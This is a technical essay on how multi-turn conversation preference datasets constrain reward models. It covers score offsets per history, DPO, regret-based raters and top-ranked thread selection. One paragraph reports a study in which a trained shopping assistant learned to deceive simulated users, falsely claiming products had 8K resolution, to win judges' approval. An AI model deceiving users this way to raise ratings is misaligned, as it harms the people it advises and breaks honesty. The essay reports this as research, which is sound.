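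Collecting judgements on the missing pairs would be a large but manageable job. If all 10,968 complete trees had the full shape, there would be about 44,000 missing pairs, and having three raters judge each would take about 132,000 judgements. Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks for the first release. That comparison somewhat understates the work, because reading two four-message conversations takes longer than checking one message for spam. But irregular trees with only one continued first reply would have fewer missing pairs, or none.

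More raters wouldn't help with an HH-RLHF conversation, because nothing follows the reply that the worker rejected. To continue from that reply, someone would have to write the user's next message, and a model would have to answer it. The worker who knew that the flat was in Scotland is no longer available to write that message.

A weakness of OpenAssistant's stored continuations is that there is usually only one per reply. In the division example, the user's message after the first reply leads to a discussion of imaginary numbers, and the message after the second leads to irrational numbers. If a new rater preferred the second conversation, the reason might be the original assistant reply, the volunteer who wrote the follow-up, or the volunteer who answered it. The early design slides showed four user messages below two assistant replies, which would have given some idea of how much depends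 on the follow-up, but the published settings specify one user message per reply. A researcher who wanted a second would have to write it or have a model write it.

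## What shared-history comparisons fix in a reward model and what they leave free

Developers convert HH-RLHF's chains and OpenAssistant's ranked trees into the same kind of training example: a history, a preferred reply and a rejected one.

### From records to training pairs

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method. Developers treat the whole conversation up to the latest user message as one long prompt and train only on the reply that follows. The rows of HH-RLHF need almost no conversion for this. For a conversation with four choices, the prompts contain one, three, five and seven messages. The model still reads the assistant's earlier replies, but only as part of the prompt.

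For OpenAssistant, Kilcher and colleagues replaced a language model's final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that outputs a single score for the last reply in a thread. They trained this model on every pair of replies to the same message, so a message with K replies gave K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

Write s for the history, y_w for the higher-ranked reply in a pair and y_l for the lower-ranked one. The loss for one group of siblings is

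loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · Σ ln σ(r(s, y_w) − r(s, y_l))

where the sum runs over all the pairs in the group. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a message with five replies from counting ten times as much as a message with two. When K is 2, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for a single choice, so the same formula covers HH-RLHF.

Every term subtracts one score from another, and both scores have the same s.

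### Adding a number to a history

Take any reward model r, and let c be any function that assigns a number to each history. It could be the length of the history, the number of times the user says "please", or a random number. Define a new reward model by

r′(s, y) = r(s, y) + c(s)

For two siblings y and y′, the added number cancels:

r′(s, y) − r′(s, y′) = [r(s, y) + c(s)] − [r(s, y′) + c(s)] = r(s, y) − r(s, y′)

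The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so r and r′ give every recorded choice the same probability. They therefore have the same training loss and the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Kilcher and colleagues evaluated their reward models by that accuracy, which couldn't have distinguished r from r′.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose two reward models agree on the probability of every choice between siblings. Because σ always increases, they must also agree on the score differences, and rearranging gives

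r′(s, y) − r(s, y) = r′(s, y′) − r(s, y′)

The equation holds for any two replies y and y′ to the same history s, so the two models differ by the same amount on every reply to that history. That amount can depend only on s. Unlimited choices between all possible replies to each history would therefore determine every difference in reward between those replies and leave exactly one free number per history.

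*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls this "a well-known under-specification issue", and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. When Bai and colleagues tested their reward models for gender bias, they looked at differences between scores because the scores themselves were "not directly meaningful". To compare several reward models, they added an offset to each so that all had the same average score. The offset shifts the scores for every history equally within a model, so it doesn't determine the free numbers inside that model.

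### The deposit conversations, scored twice

In the nine-message deposit tree, reply A gives general advice and reply B asks where the user lives. The table shows one reward model's scores before and after adding 3 to the score of every second-turn history that passes through A.

| Siblings | Original scores | Shifted scores | Predicted choice, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.2 and 0.7 | 1.2 and 0.7 | 62% choose A |
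| A1 and A2 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 4.0 and 3.2 | 69% choose A1 |
| B1 and B2 | 2.0 and 0.9 | 2.0 and 0.9 | 75% choose B1 |

If the last reply's score is used to rate the whole conversation, the original scores are 1.0 for the conversation ending in A1 and 2.0 for the one ending in B1. The conversation ending in B1 therefore ranks higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that only 27% of raters would prefer the one ending in A1. With the shifted scores of 4.0 and 2.0, the conversation ending in A1 ranks higher, and the formula predicts that 88% would prefer it. Any shift greater than 1 reverses the order.

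Adding up the scores from both turns doesn't help. The original totals are 2.2 through A and 2.7 through B, and the shift changes them to 5.2 and 2.7. Collecting more votes on the same three pairs wouldn't help either, because both models would still fit perfectly even if a million raters confirmed that 69% choose A1 over A2.

### A graph made of islands

A graph shows the same limit. Each dot is a transcript that ends in an assistant reply, and a line joins two transcripts if someone has compared them. The graph resembles a set of sports leagues. If teams never play outside their own league, we can use the results to rank the teams within each league, but not to tell whether one league's champion would beat another's.

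Bong and Rinaldo (2021) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if nobody compares items across groups, "no amount of data" can rank an item in one group against an item in another. Bradley-Terry scores are identifiable if and only if the comparison graph is connected, a classical result that *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) traces to work by Ford in 1957. Even then, the scores are identifiable only up to a constant added to all of them, which Bong and Rinaldo remove by making the scores sum to zero.

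If we draw each reply as a dot and each comparison as a line, preference datasets form many small islands with no lines between them. HH-RLHF has roughly 160,000 comparisons and nearly as many islands, each with two dots and one line. The transcript at turn 3 includes the turn-2 reply that the conversation continued from, but this adds no line because the turn-3 comparison doesn't compare that reply with anything. The nine-message OpenAssistant tree has three islands, one for each branch point.

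One more line can do a lot. Suppose enough raters compare the A1 conversation with the B1 conversation to show that B1 is ahead by 1.0. A1 is already known to be 0.8 above A2, and B1 to be 1.1 above B2. The difference between A2 and B2 then follows:

r(A2) − r(B2) = −1.0 − 0.8 + 1.1 = −0.7

The other two missing comparisons follow in the same way. If every complete tree had this shape, a researcher would need about 11,000 linking pairs instead of 44,000. Each pair would need more raters, though, because any error in the link would affect all four cross-branch differences. The saving also depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that score differences add up along a path, and real raters' choices may not fit that assumption.

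Even inside an island, the data fix less than the proof suggests. The proof assumes that the probability of each choice is known, but HH-RLHF has only one worker's choice per pair. Bong and Rinaldo explain that when an item wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting score is infinite. This applies to every preferred reply in HH-RLHF, which has one win and no losses, and to the top reply in each of OpenAssistant's merged rankings, which beats all its siblings. If each transcript had its own separately adjustable score, training would push every gap towards infinity.

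The score gaps in a reward model are finite mainly because one set of weights scores every transcript and workers made conflicting choices on similar pairs. A score difference of 0.8 between A1 and A2 is therefore an estimate based on thousands of other comparisons as well. Developers can check such estimates on held-out choices, as Bai and colleagues did, but they cannot use sibling pairs to check c(s).

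### When only the next reply matters

Most developers train reward models to improve an assistant's next reply, and for that purpose the free numbers may be irrelevant. Rafailov and colleagues proved that they are, under the usual training objective. If a policy maximises the reward model's score minus λ times the divergence from its starting point, the best policy is

π*(y | s) = π_start(y | s) · exp(r(s, y)/λ) / Z(s)

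Here Z(s) is the sum of π_start(y | s) · exp(r(s, y)/λ) over all possible replies y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(s) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and every term in Z(s) by exp(c(s)/λ), so the factor cancels and the policy stays the same.

For example, suppose λ is 1 and the starting policy gives A1 and A2 a probability of 50% each. Under the original scores, the best policy picks A1 with probability e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.2), or 69%. Under the shifted scores, the probability is e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^3.2), which is also 69%.

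Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Since all the members of such a class lead to the same policy, it's enough to learn any one of them. Their training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), depends on this. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(s, y) = λ ln[π*(y | s) / π_start(y | s)] + λ ln Z(s)

Z(s) takes a great deal of computation to estimate because it covers every reply the model could write. But it depends only on the history, so it drops out when one sibling's reward is subtracted from the other's. Developers can then put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. DPO is therefore practical because of the same freedom that makes scores useless for comparing conversations. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement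 Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) notes that the term cancels only when there are two replies to the same prompt. If each prompt has a single reply with its own rating, developers have to learn the term explicitly.

A badly chosen c(s) doesn't weaken the proof, which is about the best possible policy, but it can make that policy harder to reach in practice. Rafailov and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can become unstable when nothing offsets the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, because the training signal then varies widely.

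Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare its replies with the ones that workers had preferred. Of the computationally efficient methods they tested, only DPO improved on the preferred replies. They ran this evaluation only on test conversations with a single exchange. That was sensible for a method that picks one reply, but it couldn't reveal any problem with scores across turns.

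### When a reply changes the next history

The equivalence proof assumes that prompts come from a fixed dataset. Adding c(s) to the reward then changes every policy's average reward by the same amount, the average of c over the dataset, so it can't favour one policy over another. In a conversation, the assistant's reply becomes part of the next history and affects what the user writes next, so the average of c depends on the policy.

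Suppose developers want the assistant to choose the first reply with the highest long-run value, which is the expected score of the finished conversation if the assistant gives that reply and then follows a stated policy. Here, the policy always picks A1 after reply A and B1 after reply B. Under the original scores, A has a long-run value of 1.0 and B has 2.0, so the assistant should choose B and ask where the user lives. Under the shifted scores, A has 4.0 and B still has 2.0, so it should choose A and give the general advice. The two reward models therefore favor different first replies, even though they favor the same second-turn reply after either one.

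In general, if s₂ is the history at the second turn, the shift changes A's advantage over B by

E[c(s₂) | A] − E[c(s₂) | B]

where E is the average over the messages the user might send. This is zero only if c has the same average after both replies, and choices between siblings provide no reason to expect that.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such ambiguity matters. The data are sufficient for a task if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. Choices between sibling replies are sufficient for picking the next reply to a given history, but not for ranking finished conversations or choosing a reply for its long-run value.

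Some changes to the rewards are harmless even over many turns. In potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, any amount added to the reward at one step is balanced by an amount taken away at another. In the deposit example, the 3 points added after A would have to come off the score of reply A itself. Without discounting, the total through A would be

(1.2 − 3) + (1.0 + 3) = 2.2

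the same as before. But reply A would now score −1.8 against B's 0.7, and the model would predict that only 8% of raters choose A, when the records say 62%. The choice between A and B therefore rules out the balanced change, which would have done no harm to the totals, while all three sets of choices allow the unbalanced change, which reverses the order of the conversations.

In theory, comparisons of whole trajectories, which for an assistant are whole conversations, don't have this weakness. Skalse and colleagues proved that such comparisons determine the rewards except for potential shaping and the rewards for steps that can never occur, neither of which affects which policy is best. Their proof assumes unlimited data and raters whose mistakes follow the logistic curve exactly, so it shows the most that such comparisons could reveal. If raters only compared conversations with the same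 opening message, one number per opening would remain undetermined. The assistant can't exploit that number because the user writes the opening.

DPO's shortcut doesn't carry over directly to whole conversations. Conversations that split at the first reply have different histories at the second turn, so their Z terms differ and don't cancel. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) addresses this by constraining how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action, which makes Z the same in every state. Z still doesn't cancel when the two trajectories differ in length, so the method also needs a correction for length.

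Gao and colleagues have a separate objection to last-reply training: the stored histories may differ from those the new policy produces.

### Scores that no comparison supports

A neural reward model still outputs a score for any transcript it receives. It may score one finished deposit conversation 1.0 and another 2.0, and a developer can subtract the two. The difference depends on how the model generalises from other comparisons, what the underlying language model learned before, and the details of training.

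It may be a good guess. If raters in many other conversations preferred replies that named the right tribunal, the model may have learned to score such replies highly wherever they appear. It may also have learned to give higher scores after friendly user messages, since the loss doesn't penalize this as long as it raises both sibling replies' scores by the same amount.

Developers sometimes remove this freedom by convention. Kilcher and colleagues mention an optional term that keeps the scores from drifting too far. In 2023, the GitHub user shahules786 posted code for a loss of this kind, which adds a small penalty on the square of each score. If c(s) could take any value for each history, the penalty would make each group of siblings average to zero. A1 and A2 would move from 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.4 and −0.4, and B1 and B2 from 2.0 and 0.9 to 0.55 and −0.55.

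B1 is still ahead of A1, but only because B2 scored low. If B2's original score had been 1.8, the penalty would have moved B1 to 0.1, below A1, even though B1 had not changed. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that normalised rewards to average zero for every prompt, which has a similar effect. Both conventions assume that the average reply after A is as good as the average reply after B, which is what anyone asking whether A was a mistake wants to find out.

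*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how reward model scores behave across prompts. They pooled replies to many prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest, a common way of filtering training data. One test set had 378 prompts with four replies each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected replies with an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would have given 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves would have given 3.73.

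They then used separately generated replies to estimate each model's average score for every prompt, and subtracted that average from the model's scores. This changes only c(s) and leaves the order of siblings the same. The average rating of the selected replies fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and by 0.15 to 0.33 for the three that had learned from pairwise preferences. The differences in those three models' average scores between prompts therefore contained useful information, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain them.

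But on another dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores and essentially none of the variance in human ratings. Score cutoffs also didn't transfer well between datasets. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of replies in part of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2.

The usual accuracy test can favour a reward model that is worse at comparing replies to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models on human ratings, with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without the term ordered replies to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), but the replies they selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average. *From Approximation to Emergence*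 recommends checking a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later behaviour. Only the last check could reveal an error in c(s), and only if developers let the conversations continue.

These experiments pooled separate prompts, and the results could differ for two branches of one conversation. The branches share an opening and usually a topic, which removes some irrelevant variation. But the difference that matters may also be subtler, such as when an answer is well written but concerns the wrong court.

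Ratings could supply some of the missing information. OpenAssistant's first release includes 461,292 quality ratings alongside the rankings, and each rating applies to one message without needing a sibling. Unlike a comparison, a rating would pull c(s) towards a particular value. However, the volunteers rated each message as a contribution to the thread above it, according to how well it followed the guidelines. A clear and accurate answer about small claims could get top marks for helpfulness from someone who never considered whether the conversation should have turned to small claims. The HelpSteer2 ratings may have a similar limitation. If people grade a reply by how well it handles its prompt, a good reply gets a high rating whether the history is good or bad.

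## What a choice at one turn says about an earlier parting of ways

When a rater picks reply A over reply B, the dataset records the choice but not the reason. The rater may have thought A was the better message on its own, or may have expected the conversation to go better after A. The reason matters when a conversation goes wrong at the third turn and someone wants to know whether the first reply caused the problem. The choice is evidence about that if the rater considered how the conversation would continue, but it may not be if the rater compared only the two messages.

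In the deposit example, suppose that raters who consider only the two replies would score A, the general advice, at 1.0 and B, the question about where the user lives, at 0.5. The gap is half a point, as before, so they would again prefer A with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. Now suppose that the finished conversation following A should score 1.0 and the one following B should score 2.0. Raters who read both to the end would prefer B's conversation with probability σ(1.0), or 73%. A dataset with only the first comparison would show a preference for A, and a developer who treated that as a preference between the full conversations would rank them in the wrong order.

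### Reward and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) express both readings mathematically in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Most research on learning from preferences assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the reward earned within each, which the paper calls partial return. The alternative is that people compare them by regret, which is how far each stretch falls short of the best possible behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has earned more reward because nothing bad has happened to it yet, but the second has lower regret, and Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second clip.

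For a single reply, the regret is

regret(s, y) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, y)

Here Q\*(s, y) is the long-run value of reply y after history s if the best possible policy carries on from it, and V\*(s) is the long-run value of the best reply available. Siblings share V\*(s), so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B | s) = σ(Q\*(s, A) − Q\*(s, B))

Under partial return, the same probability is σ(r(s, A) − r(s, B)), where r is the immediate reward. Both formulas give each reply one number and subtract, so any set of choices between sibling replies that fits one formula also fits the other. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) makes this point about language models in general, saying that most of their training data concerns single-step decisions, where the two accounts do not differ.

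Longer stretches of behaviour can distinguish the regret model from the partial return model. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world, where an agent moves from square to square, and found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. So people do look ahead, at least in a small world whose rules they have been taught. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues concede that this will be less true where people lack expertise, and tenancy law is such a subject.

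A later paper by the same group, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), applies the idea to chat assistants. Developers of multi-turn assistants, including Bai and colleagues, train the policy to maximise the score of its next reply and ignore everything after it. This is hard to justify if the score is an immediate reward, because rewards in a multi-step task should be summed. But if raters judge by regret, the score already accounts for what comes later, so choosing the highest-scoring reply at every turn is the right policy and the code doesn't need to change.

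Knox and colleagues think this may explain why turn-by-turn training works so well, but the success of the training doesn't establish it. Replies that look better when raters choose them may usually lead to better conversations too. If so, training on choices from raters who never looked ahead would produce much the same assistant.

Raters' habits also depend on what developers ask of them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested ways of moving people towards one account or the other, including training them to follow a chosen account and rewording the question. Rewording had significant effects only for some accounts in some settings. HH-RLHF's longer instructions encouraged workers to value replies that drew out useful information, whereas OpenAssistant instructed rankers to consider which reply best satisfied the request. The same people could therefore judge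 the same pair of replies differently for the two datasets.

### A question nobody has answered yet

Lang and colleagues doubt that raters can judge a clarifying question before seeing the user's answer and how the assistant uses it. They also warn that collecting preferences between intermediate replies could introduce "destructive biases", because later replies can dramatically change the quality of an earlier one.

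However, many raters can make a decent guess. Anyone who has rented in both England and Scotland knows why the country matters, and a worker in HH-RLHF knows their own answer before the assistant asks. The argument is stronger when a question's value depends on who the user is and what they mean.

Suppose three raters live in England and one in Scotland, and that A's advice about small claims leads to a conversation worth 2.0 in England and 1.0 in Scotland. B's question takes everyone a moment and leads to a conversation worth 1.9 to all four. If each rater votes for the reply that serves them better, A wins by three votes to one. The average outcome is 1.75 for A and 1.9 for B, so an assistant that doesn't know where its users live should ask. The worse reply wins even though every rater predicted their own conversation perfectly. Zhang and colleagues criticise datasets, including OpenAssistant,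 for merging several people's judgements into one label in this way.

Such cases aren't rare. Zhang and colleagues used AmbigQA, a dataset built from real Google queries, and its annotators found about 56% of the queries ambiguous. Those are short factual questions, so the share could be quite different for requests to a chat assistant.

### Raters with perfect foresight

The best case for turn-level data is a rater who knows the long-run value of every reply. To find out what such a rater's choices would reveal, take a finished conversation with T assistant replies and a final score G. Fix a policy that carries on from any point. Let Q(s, y) be the long-run value of reply y after history s under that policy, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the replies the policy might give. Then

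G = V(s₁) + Σ [Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t)] + Σ [V(s_(t+1)) − Q(s_t, y_t)]

The first sum runs over all T replies and the second over the T − 1 user messages between them. Everything cancels except Q(s_T, y_T), which equals G because the conversation ends with that reply.

V(s₁) is the expected score given only the user's opening message. Each term in the first sum compares a reply with the policy's average at that history. Each term in the second sum is how much the user's next message raises or lowers the expected score from what it was just after the reply. These changes average to zero over the messages users might send. The regret model removes the same kind of luck, so under it, buying a lottery ticket can be a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

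Suppose the policy gives A and B equally often as first replies to users in Scotland and always picks the better second reply. After A, one user in five mentions Scotland unprompted and the conversation ends at 2.0. The other four don't, and it ends at 1.0. After B, nine users in ten answer the question and end at 2.0, while the tenth closes the window, for a score of 0. The long-run values are therefore 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B, and the starting value is 1.5. The four finished conversations from the nine-message tree split up like this:

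| Conversation | Starting value | First reply | User's message | Second reply | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A1 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A, then A2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| B, then B1 | 1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B, then B2 | 1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 |

Comparing A1 with A2 reveals the gap of 0.8 in the second-reply column, since the two conversations are otherwise the same. A rater with perfect foresight who compares A with B reveals the gap of 0.6 in the first-reply column and chooses B 65% of the time. But the finished conversations A1 and B1 differ by 1.0, and the other 0.4 comes from what the users wrote. No choice between siblings compares one user message with another, so these choices provide no information about the column for user messages. This is the free number per history again, and it remains even when raters make no mistakes.

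The loss is smaller than it may seem, because someone who wants to know whether the assistant should have asked about Scotland needs the first-reply column, and luck would only obscure the answer. Raters with perfect foresight would answer that question directly by choosing between A and B, since giving the general advice was worse by 0.6 points on average. How useful turn-level data is as evidence about earlier turns therefore depends on how well raters can look ahead.

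HH-RLHF workers write the next message themselves, so they can partly predict it. A worker from Scotland may know that they won't mention the country unless the assistant asks, and that they will answer if it does. For this worker, A leads to 1.0 and B to 2.0, so with perfect foresight they choose B 73% of the time. An OpenAssistant ranker doesn't know who will write the next message, so at best they choose B 65% of the time, the rate for an average user. Neither can see what the assistant will write next, but the worker's choice is better evidence about this conversation, while the ranker's would be better evidence about the next user's.

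### Which assistant carries on?

Every figure in that table depends on the policy. Suppose the assistant knows nothing about Scottish deposits. After A, its conversations end at 1.0 whether or not the user mentions Scotland. After B, they end at 0.9 because the assistant can't use the user's answer, or at 0 if the user leaves, which averages 0.81. General advice is now the better first reply, and 55% of raters with perfect foresight would choose it.

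HH-RLHF workers talked to models from 2022 or earlier. A worker who had learned that the assistant made poor use of answers to its questions had good reason to prefer a direct reply, but that preference may be a poor guide for a current assistant. In OpenAssistant, a different volunteer usually wrote the next reply, so a ranker who looked ahead would have had to imagine a typical contributor. Neither dataset records which continuation the rater had in mind.

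Raters can also be wrong about what follows. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person guiding a robot to treasure on a grid. The person mistakenly believes the robot can leave by the left edge and reappear on the right, so they prefer a step to the left. A learning algorithm that has the correct map, and is built on the assumption that the person has it too, will assign reward to the left edge itself. Similarly, a rater who thinks every British tenant can use the small claims court may choose A, and a reward model may learn to score small-claims advice highly wherever it appears.

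They address this by modeling a choice as based on the reward so far plus the person's own estimate, accurate or not, of what comes later. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the person's goals can then be inferred from preferences between partial trajectories even when the person's beliefs are mistaken. But the theorem requires preferences between trajectories of many lengths and starting points. A choice between two sibling replies depends only on the sum of the reward and the estimate for each transcript, so no number of sibling choices can separate the two.

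The assistant can influence the forecasts, so mistakes in them can do more harm than random ones would. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to advise simulated shoppers choosing among three products. Only the assistant could see all the product features. A larger model played the shoppers and judged the service. When it judged before learning whether the purchase met the shopper's needs, training raised the shoppers' satisfaction but pushed the real value of their purchases below zero, which was worse than buying nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the judge was shown a simulated outcome first, satisfaction and real value both rose.

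The shoppers had few ways to check what the assistant told them, which made this setting unusually favourable to deception, but the mechanism also applies to ordinary chat. Raters base their forecasts partly on the reply they are judging, and a confident reply about the wrong court leads them to expect a better outcome than an honest question does. They therefore probably err towards replies that sound as if they have settled the matter.

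### The user's next message

The records contain a preference at every branch point the conversation reached, and each preference holds only for the history before it. They also contain the user's next message, which raters couldn't see when they chose. For example, a reply to "What should I write to my landlord?" may look fine until the user answers that they sent the letter two weeks ago.

Several recent papers treat such messages as feedback. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which builds tests from coding conversations, counts a follow-up as positive if the user confirms that an answer worked or gives thanks that clearly refer to its usefulness. It counts corrections as negative, along with requests for clarification that suggest the answer failed. "Scotland" in answer to reply B is neither positive nor negative by these definitions, although it may be the most useful message in the conversation.

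The share of user messages that contain feedback depends on how feedback is defined and which conversations are studied. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages in about 110 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second user messages contained feedback on the previous reply, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the feedback was negative. In the LMSYS sample, only 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, even though an earlier study had picked those conversations because they contained it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) counts only concrete comments that the assistant can act on, and finds them in 30.5% of later user messages. Another 33.1% refer back without such comments, and 36.4% start a new request.

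Follow-ups are even more informative when an assistant takes actions as well as writing text. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), which simulates users of AI agents, users explicitly point out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn agent sessions, and 36% of these corrections come after the agent has run a tool. In those cases, the user is reacting to a file or a result that didn't exist when the agent chose its action. HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant contain only text, so their users had fewer consequences to react to.

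Liu and colleagues also show how much a follow-up can change the assessment of a reply. They took LMSYS conversations in which the user had complained and used a reward model to compare the assistant's first reply with its next one. The reward model favoured the later reply 25% of the time when the complaint was left out and 58% of the time when it was included. Some of that change is unsurprising, because a reply that fixes one detail makes a poor answer to the original question. Still, the model's preference depended on a message that no rater at the first turn could have read.

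Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used follow-ups as a training signal. Using the content of complaints helped on short questions written for a test, but not on longer and more complex ones. Feedback was also hard to detect. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it caught only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Praise can mislead too, because many of the LMSYS prompts that led to it were attempts to get harmful output, and users were thanking the model for complying. This problem should be worse in HH-RLHF's red-team conversations, where the task was to provoke harm.

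In HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, the follow-up is direct evidence only about the continued reply, but the worker who wrote it also chose that reply over the other. If they complain about the reply they preferred, they presumably wouldn't have been happy with the rejected one either, so the complaint is some evidence against both. If they are pleased, the rejected reply could still have been nearly as good or much worse.

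In an OpenAssistant tree, sibling replies A and B can each have a user follow-up. If the follow-up to A is a complaint and the follow-up to B moves the task forward, that is some evidence that B was the better reply. But different volunteers often wrote the two follow-ups, and the guidelines encouraged variety, so a change of direction may have nothing to do with the reply. A single pair of follow-ups is therefore weak evidence about the two replies, but a pattern across thousands of trees could help show, for example, whether clarifying questions tend to get useful answers.

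### A promise

Some replies change the standard for judging later ones. Suppose a user studying for a driving theory test asks the assistant to quiz them without revealing any answers until the end, even if they beg. In one reply, the assistant promises to withhold the answers. In an alternative reply to the same message, it offers to run the quiz but says it will give an answer whenever the user wants one. Five questions in, the user is stuck and asks for the answer.

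Raters can compare a reply that keeps the promise with one that breaks it if the assistant made the promise; otherwise, they can compare different ways of giving the answer. The reply that breaks the promise might match, word for word, a good reply in the conversation without the promise. Raters would rightly mark it down where the promise was made and approve of it where it wasn't.

Suppose the finished conversation scores 1.5 if the assistant keeps its promise, 0.3 if it breaks it, and 1.0 if it never promised. The gap between keeping and breaking is 1.2, so 77% of raters prefer keeping. If the first two scores were both 0.7 lower, at 0.8 and −0.4, the gap would be the same and 77% would still prefer keeping, but even a kept promise would score below 1.0, so the assistant shouldn't have promised. Raters' preference for keeping a promise, however strong, doesn't show whether making it was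 a good idea, because none of them compared a kept promise with a conversation that had no promise in it.

The choice at the first turn might seem to fill the gap, since raters there do compare the promise with its sibling. But to judge it they need to know how likely the assistant is to keep its word. If it does so with probability p, the long-run value of promising under the original scores is

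1.5p + 0.3(1 − p)

This exceeds 1.0 only when p is above about 0.58. A rater judging a friendly promise in the first reply can't estimate p. Training on the later comparisons is also likely to raise p, so promising could be a mistake when the rater makes the choice but a good idea after developers have trained on the data.

A score for this case would have to compare conversations inside the branch with conversations outside it. Lang and colleagues define such a score as the probability that a rater prefers the conversation a policy finishes after reaching a given history to one that another policy conducted from the opening message. The other conversation may never pass through that history, so keeping the promise would also be compared with never having made it.

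The same difficulty arises whenever an early reply commits the assistant to something, such as playing a character or following a plan. The deposit question is easier because a rater with some legal knowledge can judge the advice itself. A promise is harder to judge because its value depends almost entirely on what the assistant does later.

### Taking the top reply at every turn

Despite these problems, developers have often treated the path through the top-ranked replies as the best conversation in a tree. Kilcher and colleagues trained one version of Falcon, an open language model with 40 billion parameters, only on top-ranked threads from OpenAssistant. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on training large models with less memory, did the same for its Guanaco family of models, selecting the top reply at every level of each OpenAssistant tree and training on the whole resulting conversation. The paper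 handled HH-RLHF the same way.

The results were good for their time. On the Vicuna benchmark, in which a model answers 80 questions, GPT-4 gave the largest Guanaco model 99.3% of the score it gave ChatGPT, and human raters preferred Guanaco in direct comparisons. The Falcon model trained on top-ranked threads scored 1192 Elo on a Vicuna-based test, against 1110 for ChatGPT and 1053 for a Falcon model trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant and other data. The mixed-data model did better on the other three benchmarks, one of which tested programming. Kilcher and colleagues changed several things at once between the two Falcon models, and the mixture kept the top two replies to each message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing top-ranked threads.

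These tests also don't show whether the chosen threads were the best conversations. The Vicuna questions have no earlier turns. For a second benchmark, *QLoRA* used 953 user messages from OpenAssistant and included the earlier turns in the prompt, but the models wrote only the next reply. GPT-4 judged Guanaco and ChatGPT almost equal on that benchmark. The scores do support the claim that top-ranked replies are good examples for a model that has to write one reply.

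That is mostly what this kind of training needs. The model learns to imitate replies to given histories, and rankers preferred each top-ranked reply to the other replies to the same history. If rankers judged long-run value well, the path of top-ranked replies would be better justified, because choosing the reply with the highest long-run value at each turn gives the best expected outcome. The path could also work if rankers had no foresight, as long as the replies that looked best rarely made the rest of the conversation worse. That seems likely for a request to translate a paragraph or explain a theorem.

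It fails in the deposit tree. If each of three volunteers prefers A with probability 62%, independently, then A wins the majority vote with probability

0.62³ + 3 × 0.62² × 0.38 = 0.68

So about two times in three, the top-ranked path goes through A and then A1, the better of two replies about the wrong court. That path scores 1.0, while the discarded conversation through B1 would have scored 2.0. More volunteers would make this worse, because a larger majority vote would more reliably reflect the common preference for A.

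OpenAssistant ranked replies after the conversation tree had grown, so the top-ranked first reply may be one that nobody continued. The selected thread then stops after one exchange, even if a lower-ranked reply led to a long and useful conversation. Training on many such threads gives a model fewer examples of how to continue a conversation.

Training on the path through A teaches a model to give general advice first and then answer the follow-up competently. A benchmark with fixed earlier turns doesn't test the model's own first reply, so the model can score well on the second reply even if its first would have led to a worse conversation.

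## Completing both branches before comparing them

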